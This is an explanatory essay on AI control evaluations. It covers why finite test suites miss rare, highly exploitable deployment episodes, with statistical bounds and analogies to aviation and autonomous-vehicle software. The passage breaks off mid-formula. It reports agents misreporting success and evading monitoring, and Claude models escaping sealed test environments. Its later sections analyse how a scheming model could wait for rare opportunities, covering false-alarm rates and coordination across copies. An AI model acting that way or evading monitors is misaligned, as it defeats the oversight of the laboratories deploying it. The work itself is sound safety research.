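# Rare deployment opportunities that control evaluations never test

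## What a control evaluation measures and which situations it misses

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent serious harm if the system were trying to cause it. These tests are particularly useful to AI laboratories because they now give much of their own research and engineering to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor and a command line. Each test covers a finite set of tasks, but deployed agents work through vastly more, and a few of those may offer a much easier opportunity for harm than anything in the test. The size of this gap, and how far a laboratory can close it, depend first on what the test measures.

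### Why a laboratory tests against a hostile model

An agent that does AI research needs roughly the same access as a human researcher to the laboratory's code, computing clusters and some of its data. A model with harmful aims could use that access to do damage. It is hard to find out whether a given model has such aims, and a control evaluation is a way to work around that difficulty.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided the tests that developers should run on powerful models into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in cyber offence. Alignment evaluations measure its propensity to use those abilities for harm. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that models for internal use, such as coding assistants for a laboratory's own researchers, could also need both kinds of test before deployment.

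Neither kind is a control evaluation, but the paper proposes a rule of thumb with a similar premise. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend). A control evaluation also assumes misalignment, but it tests the safeguards around the model. It measures whether monitoring, access limits and human review would stop a model that is capable of harm and trying to cause it, and whether they would do so in time.

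Control evaluations are appealing because they don't require anyone to determine the model's intentions first. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, a model can pass an alignment test in a narrow way, for example by saying that it doesn't object to being shut down. Passing this way is no evidence of how the model would act given a real chance to preserve itself or gain influence. A model that understands its situation could also deliberately behave well during the test.

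Ordinary agents also give some reason for caution. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that published the work. Around 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, and a similar share contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent updating a set of integration tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. This looks much more like corner-cutting than a model plotting against its developer, but it means a laboratory cannot assume that an agent's account of its own work is accurate.

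METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had extensive access to unpublished data from Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A laboratory in that position has good reason to find out whether its safeguards would hold before it needs them.

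### The parts of the test

Evaluators start from a task distribution, which describes the kinds of task an agent can receive and how often each occurs. At an AI laboratory, tasks might range from repairing a broken script to rerunning the code behind a published paper to confirm its results. (The public benchmark CORE-Bench consists of tasks of the second kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded at them roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.) The evaluators then take a test suite, the finite set of tasks on which the evaluation runs, from the distribution or their best estimate of it.

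On each task, a red team plays the harmful system. The red team can be people or a model instructed or trained to misbehave. It tries to do the assigned work while also getting a specified harmful action past the safeguards, which run as they would in deployment. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed the broad types of safeguard, including monitoring the model's behaviour, isolating it from systems it doesn't need to reach, and being able to disable it quickly. They also wanted evaluators to study models both alone and inside the wider system of tools and filters. A control evaluation always tests the wider system.

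The evaluators then count the tasks on which the harmful action succeeds. If it succeeds on 3 out of 500, the measured failure rate is 0.6%. This rate depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the safeguards. The same monitor will do better on tasks with narrow permissions than on tasks where agents can access half the laboratory's systems. The rate also depends on the skill of the red team, since an unskilled one makes any safeguard look good.

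### Episodes, exploitability and rare opportunities

An episode is one run of the system on one task, in a test or in deployment. It can last a minute or many hours. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, could work for "at least" 16 hours.

The exploitability of an episode is the chance that a harmful action in it would succeed before anyone could stop it. Write e(x) for the exploitability of an episode x. If the red team attacks on every one of the m tasks in a suite, and attacks about as well as the real system could, the measured failure rate is an estimate of

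(e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₘ)) / m,

the average exploitability of the suite. The quantity e(x) describes a situation. It is high or low whether or not the model in that situation has any wish to do harm, and most of the time an episode of high exploitability will pass without incident.

A rare opportunity is an episode that seldom occurs in deployment and is unusually easy to exploit. Suppose an agent's task is to correct the date format on a chart axis. Hundreds of such jobs run every day, each in an isolated workspace with access to a single folder. One evening an engineer launches the job from a session left over from a storage migration, which gives the agent permission to change files across the whole laboratory. The instruction is worded exactly as usual. If the agent just fixes the chart, it will leave nothing unusual behind, and quite possibly no one will ever learn about the permissions.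 Yet a harmful action in this episode would be far more likely to succeed than in the others, because the restricted workspace normally provides most of the protection.

Even if a suite of thousands of episodes included that episode, it would hardly change the average score, though a model that behaved well in all the others would need only that one to cause harm.

### The scale of deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Until recently, outsiders had few figures specifically on agents working inside the laboratories. Anthropic tried to supply some in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude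 now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second monitoring system, which runs afterward, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes only about 50 of them to humans.

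An episode contains many decisions, so a billion decisions means far fewer than a billion episodes. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. This is closer to a count of episodes, since a trajectory is roughly one episode. Even 20 million in five months would be 4 million a month. Both companies' figures are self-reported, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

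Consider, then, a laboratory with a suite of 2,000 tasks and a deployment of 2 million episodes, which at OpenAI's rate is two weeks of work or less. Suppose that one kind of rare opportunity, say the chart job with the leftover permissions, occurs once in 100,000 episodes. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has published a real frequency for such a thing. The expected number of such episodes in deployment is

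2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20.

If they occur independently of one another, the chance that deployment contains none at all is about e⁻²⁰ (here e is the mathematical constant), or two in a billion. For the suite, drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance of containing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. Of fifty laboratories with suites and deployments of this size, about one would come across the opportunity in testing. All fifty would almost certainly come across it in deployment, some twenty times each. The other forty-nine would have test results that look the same as if the opportunity did not exist.

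### Three reasons an opportunity is missing

The 2% figure depends on the assumption that evaluators draw their tasks at random from the same distribution that deployment will follow. Jones and colleagues call the two distributions D_eval and D_deploy, and they distinguish two ways in which testing can miss a failure. In the first, the distributions are identical, but deployment contains so many more draws that it reaches cases the evaluation never did. In the second, the distributions differ, and deployment contains more of the cases that go wrong. For control evaluations, it helps to divide the second way by whether the evaluators didn't think of a task or couldn't build it.

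An opportunity is unsampled when the evaluators' distribution includes it but it is too rare to appear in the sample. The arithmetic above describes this case, which is the most tractable. A laboratory can enlarge the suite, though this is slow when the opportunity occurs once in 100,000 tasks. It can instead test risky situations more often than they occur, which is called upsampling. If the evaluators know that chart jobs sometimes run with leftover permissions, they can write twenty such tasks in an afternoon. They can also extrapolate from the worst results in the suite to the worst case in deployment, as Jones and colleagues do for harmful outputs of language models.

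An opportunity is unmodelled when it is of a kind nobody thought of. The suite cannot contain such an opportunity, even if the evaluators write another million tasks from the same list of ideas. Shevlane and colleagues counted unknown threat models among the main limits of evaluation, and they expected the problem to be worst with highly capable models, which could find creative routes to their goals. Openings that no one planned for do occur. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off, then got into outside organisations' real systems.

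Accounting for an unmodelled opportunity requires new information about what deployment contains, and the obvious source is the record of past deployment. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can partly correct for a difference between the evaluation and deployment distributions, but not for change over time. Inside an AI laboratory, that change can be quick. On Anthropic's scale, an AI "leads" a piece of work when it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Soni reports that Claude led 1% of the company's AI research work in March 2026 and 26% in August. An evaluation suite built from March traffic would therefore have contained few of the AI-led tasks that made up about a quarter of the work by August. The work is also speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found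 Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

An opportunity is unstageable when evaluators know about it but cannot reproduce it in a test. Sometimes a faithful test would require giving the agent the real opportunity, such as permission to change every file in the laboratory, and no sensible evaluator would give a red team that permission. Evaluators can build a copy of the laboratory, but it will lack most of the original's detail.

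The model may also be able to tell a test from real deployment. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish testing from deployment and to adapt one's behaviour accordingly. Some models now have this capability, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Evaluation awareness undermines control evaluations less than alignment evaluations, because the red team supplies the hostile behaviour and can do so knowing that it is in a test. It still matters when evaluators want to learn which moment the real model would choose. If an opportunity cannot be staged, a bigger test suite or a longer list of ideas helps little. The laboratory has to arrange its deployment so that the situation cannot arise, or find another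 kind of evidence about it.

Which of the three reasons applies depends on the laboratory as well as the episode. For a laboratory that logs every job's permissions, and so knows that they are occasionally wide, the chart job is unsampled. For a laboratory that has never checked, the same job is unmodelled, and a suite ten times the size would not help against this risk. If the leftover permissions gave access to a live system that no one can copy or put at risk, the job would be unstageable for both laboratories.

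## How much a clean test run proves about millions of episodes

Suppose the laboratory with the 2,000-task suite gets the best possible result: the red team attacks on every task, and the safeguards stop every attack. Suppose too that the tasks are a fair random sample of deployment, so an opportunity like the chart job with leftover permissions could be missing from the suite only by chance. Even then, deployment could still contain a surprisingly large number of openings.

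### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an attack would succeed in a random deployment episode, which is the same thing as the average exploitability of deployment. If the m test episodes are independent of one another, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^m. This chance shrinks as p grows. To find the highest p that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set the chance equal to 5%:

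(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/m.

For 2,000 clean tasks, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the share of episodes in which an attack would succeed. At that rate, an attack would succeed in 3,000 of 2 million episodes.

The figure of 3,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. It counts openings, so actual harm depends on whether the model attacks in any of them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the "95%" attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which is a claim that requires some view of the system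 from before the test.

The ceiling falls only in proportion to the size of the suite:

| Clean test episodes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Openings this allows in 2 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 |
| 117 million | 1 in 39 million | 0.05 |

The chart job comes up once in 100,000 episodes, which matches the third row. The laboratory would need to run about 300,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

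The laboratory needs about 6 million clean episodes, three for every episode of deployment, to bring the expected number of openings below one. This is still a fairly weak assurance, because an expected number of exactly one means a 63% chance that deployment contains at least one opening. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 117 million clean test episodes (the last row of the table), or about 58 for each episode of deployment. That is more than two years of traffic at the 4 million episodes a month estimated earlier for OpenAI's coding agents. Any test by sampling has this kind of limit, including the replays of recorded traffic that OpenAI uses before a release.

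These figures assume that no attack succeeded in the 2,000 test tasks. A single success would raise the upper bound from 3,000 openings to about 4,700.

### The same limit in aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers of safety-critical systems ran into this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, examines a typical requirement for such software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. If the chance of failure per input stays constant, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse with small chances of error, they would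 need three failures, which would take the 10,000 copies an average of 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether a record of finding and fixing bugs could replace the missing test time. They fitted a trend to one experimental program's debugging history and extended it to the required reliability. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

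Requirements this strict follow from the scale of use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the aviation standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Over thirty years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that exactly met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, counting only one critical system on each aircraft.

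Littlewood and Strigini then worked out what a period of perfect running should lead an observer to expect. They assumed a constant failure rate λ and an observer who beforehand treats every rate as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t, which is e^(−λt), over this belief gives

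t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If we count episodes instead of hours, 2,000 clean episodes give a chance of 2,000/2,002,000, or about 0.1%, that the next 2 million contain no opening. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the observer's starting belief is rather unrealistic. It is pessimistic for most systems that anyone would consider deploying. But they argued that representing ignorance differently could not remove a gap of several orders of magnitude.

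When testing can't show that software is reliable enough, one option is to design the rest of the system to depend on it less. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for instance, did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. By the rule of three, 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure.

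Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked the same question about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They applied the formula above to miles instead of episodes, starting from the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

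Cars that do not drive perfectly need a much longer test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar estimates for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. It matters little for the 5 billion, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough to make the approximation tolerable. Tests for more common events need far fewer miles. Under 4 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

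AI agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a laboratory can run many separate episodes in parallel. At OpenAI's estimated rate, 6 million episodes is only about six weeks of traffic. Butler and Finelli recognised that a system that receives inputs slowly in use, but that testers can run quickly, may be testable to very high reliability. The main obstacle for a control evaluation is cost. A test episode uses roughly as much computing as a real one, so running three test episodes for each deployed one would cost about three times as much as running the deployed episodes. Someone also has to build the tasks, and someone or something has to judge whether each attack succeeded.

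### Starting from prior evidence

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a co-author of the study by Zhao and colleagues objected to the RAND calculation because nobody deploys a system knowing only its test score. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

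Bayesian statistics offers a way to estimate how much a clean test run proves. The assessor states a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it on the results. Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little a short test can add. In one of their examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and an assessor concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must already have put the chance at 46% before the test.

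The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues warned that few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. If they choose one for mathematical convenience, they add assumptions they never meant to make, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can decide the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to impose some discipline on this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test. Say that the assessor wants to claim a rate of at most b, which is higher than ε, and that the prior confidence in ε is θ. For a clean run, the worst prior puts the good possibility exactly at ε and the bad one only just above b, where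 a clean run does least to rule it out. After m clean episodes, confidence in the bound b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^m / [θ(1 − ε)^m + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^m].

In the running example, b is set at 1 in 2 million so that deployment should contain at most one opening on average. If ε is ten times lower and θ is 90%, the 2,000 clean tasks raise the laboratory's confidence from 90% to 90.01%. To reach 95%, it would need about 1.7 million clean tasks. If its prior confidence were 50%, it would need 6.5 million to reach 95%, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

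The same 2,000 tasks can support a more modest claim. If the laboratory wants to claim only that the rate is at most 0.1%, and begins 90% confident that it is at most 0.01%, a clean run raises its confidence to about 98%. But at a rate of 0.1%, there would still be 2,000 openings in deployment.

Prior evidence can thus greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is already strong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the approach to developers on the grounds that relatively high prior confidence in a vehicle could reduce the required miles to a feasible number. Zhao and colleagues suggested that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods even if the rest of the vehicle depends on machine learning. A laboratory's closest equivalent is probably the plain software that grants and refuses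 permissions, which its engineers can check far more thoroughly than they can check a model.

A good track record helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five earlier successes give 86%, and it takes eighteen to reach 95%. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for successive AI models doing new kinds of work. Also, if earlier models were not disposed to cause harm, their deployments would have passed without incident however many opportunities for harm they contained. Eighteen such deployments could then be good evidence about how the models behave but almost no evidence about how exploitable the deployments were.

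### When the test episodes are not independent

The rule of three assumes that episodes are independent, which is rarely true of a hand-written suite. Suppose the evaluators made their 2,000 tasks by writing 20 variants of each of 100 basic designs. If all the variants of a design would always give the same result, the evaluators have only 100 independent results. The upper bound then rises from 0.15% to about 3%, or from 3,000 openings in deployment to about 60,000. Real variants differ somewhat, so the right bound lies between these extremes.

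The episodes also share a red team. If the red team consists of copies of one model, any approach that model never produces will be missing from all 2,000 attacks and from later runs with the same red team on new tasks. If the red team succeeds on average only half as often as the deployed system would, the bound doubles to 0.3%, or 6,000 openings. A grader that misses half of the successful attacks has the same effect, and neither error shows up in the score.

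Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. In their model, a failure can make the next failure more likely. In their example, an assessor begins 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every clean result increases confidence in that claim if the tests are independent, but if the assessor gives some credence to positive correlation, confidence rises for a while and then falls, even though no test fails.

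Past a certain point, more clean results can lower confidence in a system. A very long clean run could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from an unreliable one whose tests are too easy or miss its failures, and further clean results eventually favour the second explanation. Salako and Zhao found that in some cases a few failures would support more confidence than none, since they show that the test can detect a failure. If the assessor thinks the system may be entirely free of faults, confidence does not decline, but it levels off short of certainty. Evaluators whose red team never succeeds should therefore check that it can, for instance by removing a safeguard in the test environment and seeing whether attacks start to get through.

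Dependence also matters in deployment, but differently. The earlier calculation gave 20 expected chart jobs with leftover permissions and almost no chance of avoiding them all. Suppose instead that these jobs come in batches of 20, each following a storage migration, and that a batch occurs on average once per 2 million episodes. The expected number is still 20, but the chance of having none rises to 37%. But a laboratory that has one such job will probably have 20 within a short time, so a harmful model that missed the first would soon have another opportunity.

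A laboratory can test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, if each fails once in 1,000 episodes, both fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli examined the same argument for aircraft, where engineers proposed to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish independence at the required level. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two safeguards may well fail on the same unusual episode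 for the same reason. The laboratory therefore has to measure how often they fail together, which requires the large sample that separate testing was meant to avoid.

### When the suite does not match deployment

Salako and Zhao require that each test case be as likely to come up in testing as in real operation. A suite that evaluators wrote by hand does not meet this requirement, so the bound can be too high or too low.

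How wrong depends on the situations that matter most. Write d(x) for the share of deployment made up of situation x, s(x) for its share of the distribution behind the suite, and e(x) for its exploitability. Suppose that for every exploitable situation, d(x) is at most w times s(x). Then the failure rate in deployment is

Σ d(x)e(x) ≤ w Σ s(x)e(x) ≤ 3w/m,

where the last step applies the rule of three to the suite. If evaluators include some kinds of exploitable episode at only a tenth of their real frequency, w is 10, and the ceiling rises from 3,000 openings to 30,000. If they include every exploitable kind at ten times its real frequency, w is 0.1 and the ceiling falls to 300. This is the statistical case for upsampling. Evaluators who write only hard tasks may therefore have a much better bound than 3/m suggests, but only for the kinds of situation they thought of.

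For an unmodelled opportunity, s(x) is zero, so no value of w satisfies the condition and the clean run gives no bound. Suppose 1% of 2 million deployment episodes involve situations with no counterpart in the suite. The clean run cannot rule out that all 20,000 of them are exploitable.

Records of past deployment can help evaluators estimate d(x), but how much they help depends on what they contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs from a self-driving car's safety monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real hazard, and a coarse log may record only that it failed. They showed that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A laboratory that logs only whether an episode ended in an alarm has a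 similar problem, because it cannot tell from the log which episodes had unusual permissions.

Salako and Muhammad also limit a claim to one stable set of conditions, such as a single software version driving in a city by day within a narrow range of speeds. Conditions in an AI laboratory seldom stay stable for long. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work, for example, has grown rapidly. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after such a change as two separate unknowns, so old results count only as far as the assessor can justify a link between the two rates. Some developers respond by widening deployment in stages, so that the evidence comes from the current system doing its current work.

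## Why a model that can wait makes average results misleading

The bounds in the last section apply to average exploitability, which is a fair guide to harm if a system's harmful actions are spread randomly across its work, but a poor one if the system acts harmfully only where it is likely to succeed.

Suppose the laboratory's safeguards are decent but imperfect. A harmful action succeeds in 1% of ordinary episodes and in 90% of rare opportunities such as the chart job with leftover permissions, which still come up once in 100,000 episodes. Average exploitability is then

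0.99999 × 1% + 0.00001 × 90% ≈ 1.001%.

The rare opportunities raise the average by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A red team that attacks on 2,000 random tasks will measure about 1%, give or take 0.4 points from chance alone.

### Random failures and chosen moments

Two models could each attempt 20 harmful actions in the 2 million episodes of deployment. One does so at random, so nearly all its attempts fall in ordinary episodes. The other, a selective model, acts harmfully only in episodes of high exploitability, so it makes its 20 attempts in the 20 rare opportunities.

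Over 20 attempts, the random model would succeed 0.2 times on average (20 × 1%), and the selective model 18 times (20 × 90%). If the laboratory withdraws a model as soon as it blocks one attempt, the random model has a 1% chance of doing any harm first, and the selective model has a 90% chance. A control evaluation gives the same result for both, because the red team supplies the attacks and the safeguards are identical.

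The general relationship is simple. Write a(x) for the chance that the model acts harmfully in episode x, and E for the average over all deployment episodes. The rate of successful harm per episode is

E[a(x)e(x)] = E[a(x)] × E[e(x)] + Cov(a, e).

The covariance, Cov(a, e), measures how much the model's harmful actions concentrate in the exploitable episodes. It is zero for a model that fails at random, so evaluators can estimate the harm by multiplying the measured failure rate by an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. For the selective model in the example, that product captures only about 1% of the harm, and the covariance accounts for the rest. A test in which the red team attacks in every episode gives no estimate of the covariance.

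Training can also miss rare failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that developers usually train machine learning systems to do well on average, which can leave the chance of a rare catastrophic action uncontrolled. There may be too many possible inputs to search for the ones that trigger such an action.

Probabilities matter as well as worst cases. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an online essay, observes that the training process isn't trying to kill anyone. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, not on whether one exists. The same reasoning applies to episodes when a system fails at random. But a selective model searches for episodes it can exploit, so a single highly exploitable one may be enough. Worst-case reasoning therefore suits the question of which episode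 a selective model would use, but whether training produces such a model is still a question of probability.

### When the red team chooses its tasks

Evaluators can improve the test by letting the red team, too, choose when to attack. It reads all the tasks and attacks only where it expects to succeed, and the evaluators report its success rate on the tasks it chose. If it chooses well, the evaluation measures the worst case in the suite.

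The worst case in deployment can still be much worse than the worst case in the evaluation. In the running example, a suite of 2,000 random tasks has a 98% chance of containing no rare opportunity. If it contains none, the red team can choose only from ordinary tasks, and its success rate stays at 1% however carefully it picks.

Real exploitability probably varies more smoothly than this, but a similar problem remains. If test and deployment episodes come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, each of the 2,002,000 episodes is equally likely to be the most exploitable one. The chance that it occurs in deployment is therefore 2,000,000/2,002,000, or 99.9%. On average, about 1,000 deployment episodes will be more exploitable than any in the test suite.

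The shape of the distribution determines how much more exploitable the worst deployment episodes are than the worst tasks in the test suite. Suppose two laboratories both have an average exploitability of 1%. At the first, the number of episodes above a given level of exploitability falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra percentage point (an exponential distribution). The most exploitable task in its suite will typically be around 8%, and the most exploitable episode in deployment around 15%. At the second, highly exploitable episodes are less rare, because the number above a given level falls only by a factor of four each time that level doubles. The most exploitable task in its suite will typically be about 27%, but its deployment will contain about 60 episodes above 90%.

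A red team that attacks everywhere would score about 1% at both laboratories. A selective red team would score 8% at one and 27% at the other, provided it can attack the same task enough times to measure its success rate there. Both figures are below the maximum success rate in deployment, and a laboratory that took 27% as its worst case would underestimate that maximum by a factor of more than three.

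### What a model would need in order to wait

This matters much more if a model might choose when to misbehave. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) analyses "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A model would be doing something similar if it behaved well during testing and routine work while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave.

To wait for a rare opportunity, a model would first need a goal that lasts across episodes. A model with no memory of earlier episodes can have such a goal only if training has built it into the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour and that all its copies share. The published evidence mostly suggests that recent models lack such goals. In October 2025, Anthropic was moderately confident that its Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The company reached a similar judgement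 about Mythos Preview in 2026, although it had seen that model willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks.

Those are a developer's judgements of its own products, but outside experiments point the same way. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues placed agents in four realistic settings where an agent that sought resources or its own preservation would have had reason to scheme. According to Elstner's summary of the 2026 results, the agents hardly ever schemed by default, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did so 3% of the time in one setting. Adding text written by the researchers to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but adding text from real products' instructions rarely did. Current models can evidently pursue such goals when a prompt pushes them to, but they seldom seem to have the goals otherwise. The measured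 rate would also have been about zero if the agents had schemed once in 100,000 episodes.

The model would also have to recognise an opportunity when it came. In the chart job, it would have to notice that it could change files far outside its folder, though it doesn't need to check this to fix a date format. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tests of whether models can reason about themselves and their deployment, and found no concerning level of this ability in any model they tested.

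Recognising real opportunities is of little use if the model also sees them where they don't exist. Because ordinary episodes are so much more common, even a small rate of false alarms ruins a waiting strategy. Suppose the model recognises all 20 real opportunities but sometimes mistakes an ordinary episode for one:

| Rate of false alarms in ordinary episodes | False alarms in 2 million episodes | Share of all attempts that succeed |
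|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 46% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 82% |

A model that recognizes 99.9% of ordinary episodes as ordinary does barely better than one that acts at random, and it gives the laboratory nearly 2,000 blocked attempts to investigate. To do well, it has to mistake ordinary episodes for opportunities less often than real opportunities occur.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes a test of whether the model could pick good opportunities. Anthropic gave the model hidden side tasks and told it to attempt only those it was confident it could complete. On one set of tasks, the most effective wording of this instruction led the model to attempt a single task, at which it succeeded about 35% of the time, well above its usual rate. On another set, the same wording made it attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often on those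 it chose. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably pick good opportunities, but warned that the tests did not closely match the situations it was worried about. It also could not entirely rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

Many copies of a model run at the same time, and copies that share no memory would have to make consistent choices. They could still miss most real opportunities, as long as they almost never acted on a false one. If each copy acted on only one in ten of the real opportunities it met, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 led to an attempt. But if one copy in a thousand acted too early, the result would be the one in the top row of the table.

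Research on how consistently models behave gives mixed evidence. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by choosing the same option without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family matched one another more often than a mixed group did. Extra reasoning did not help. One model gave increasingly elaborate justifications, then often made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a randomly ordered list. Doing the assigned work is an obvious default for copies that are waiting, which makes their problem easier than these games, but they must also depart from that default only in the right few episodes, which makes it harder.

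Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency more directly. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance.

In every model and task measured, variance made up a larger share of error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This suggests that a decision reached after hours of complex agentic work could easily differ between copies of a model. However, the tests used 2025 models and mostly tasks with known correct answers, so they measured mistakes, and a waiting model might not make any until it acted. In one model family, larger models were also more consistent on easy questions. If a capable model can easily notice unusually wide permissions, its copies might respond to them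 quite consistently.

Finally, an opportunity has to come before the laboratory retrains or replaces the model. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months. If it could not escape human control for at least a year, it would have no reason to scheme to escape. If only a model two generations later could escape, the earlier model would have a reason to scheme only if its goals would survive in its successors or it had some other reason to help them.

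A rare permissions error is a much nearer prospect. Suppose that a blocked attempt ends the model's deployment, so that it effectively gets one try. Let r be the chance that an episode is a rare opportunity, and h the chance that the laboratory replaces the model after any given episode. A waiting model meets an opportunity before its replacement with probability of about r/(r + h), so its chance of success is about

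0.9 × r/(r + h).

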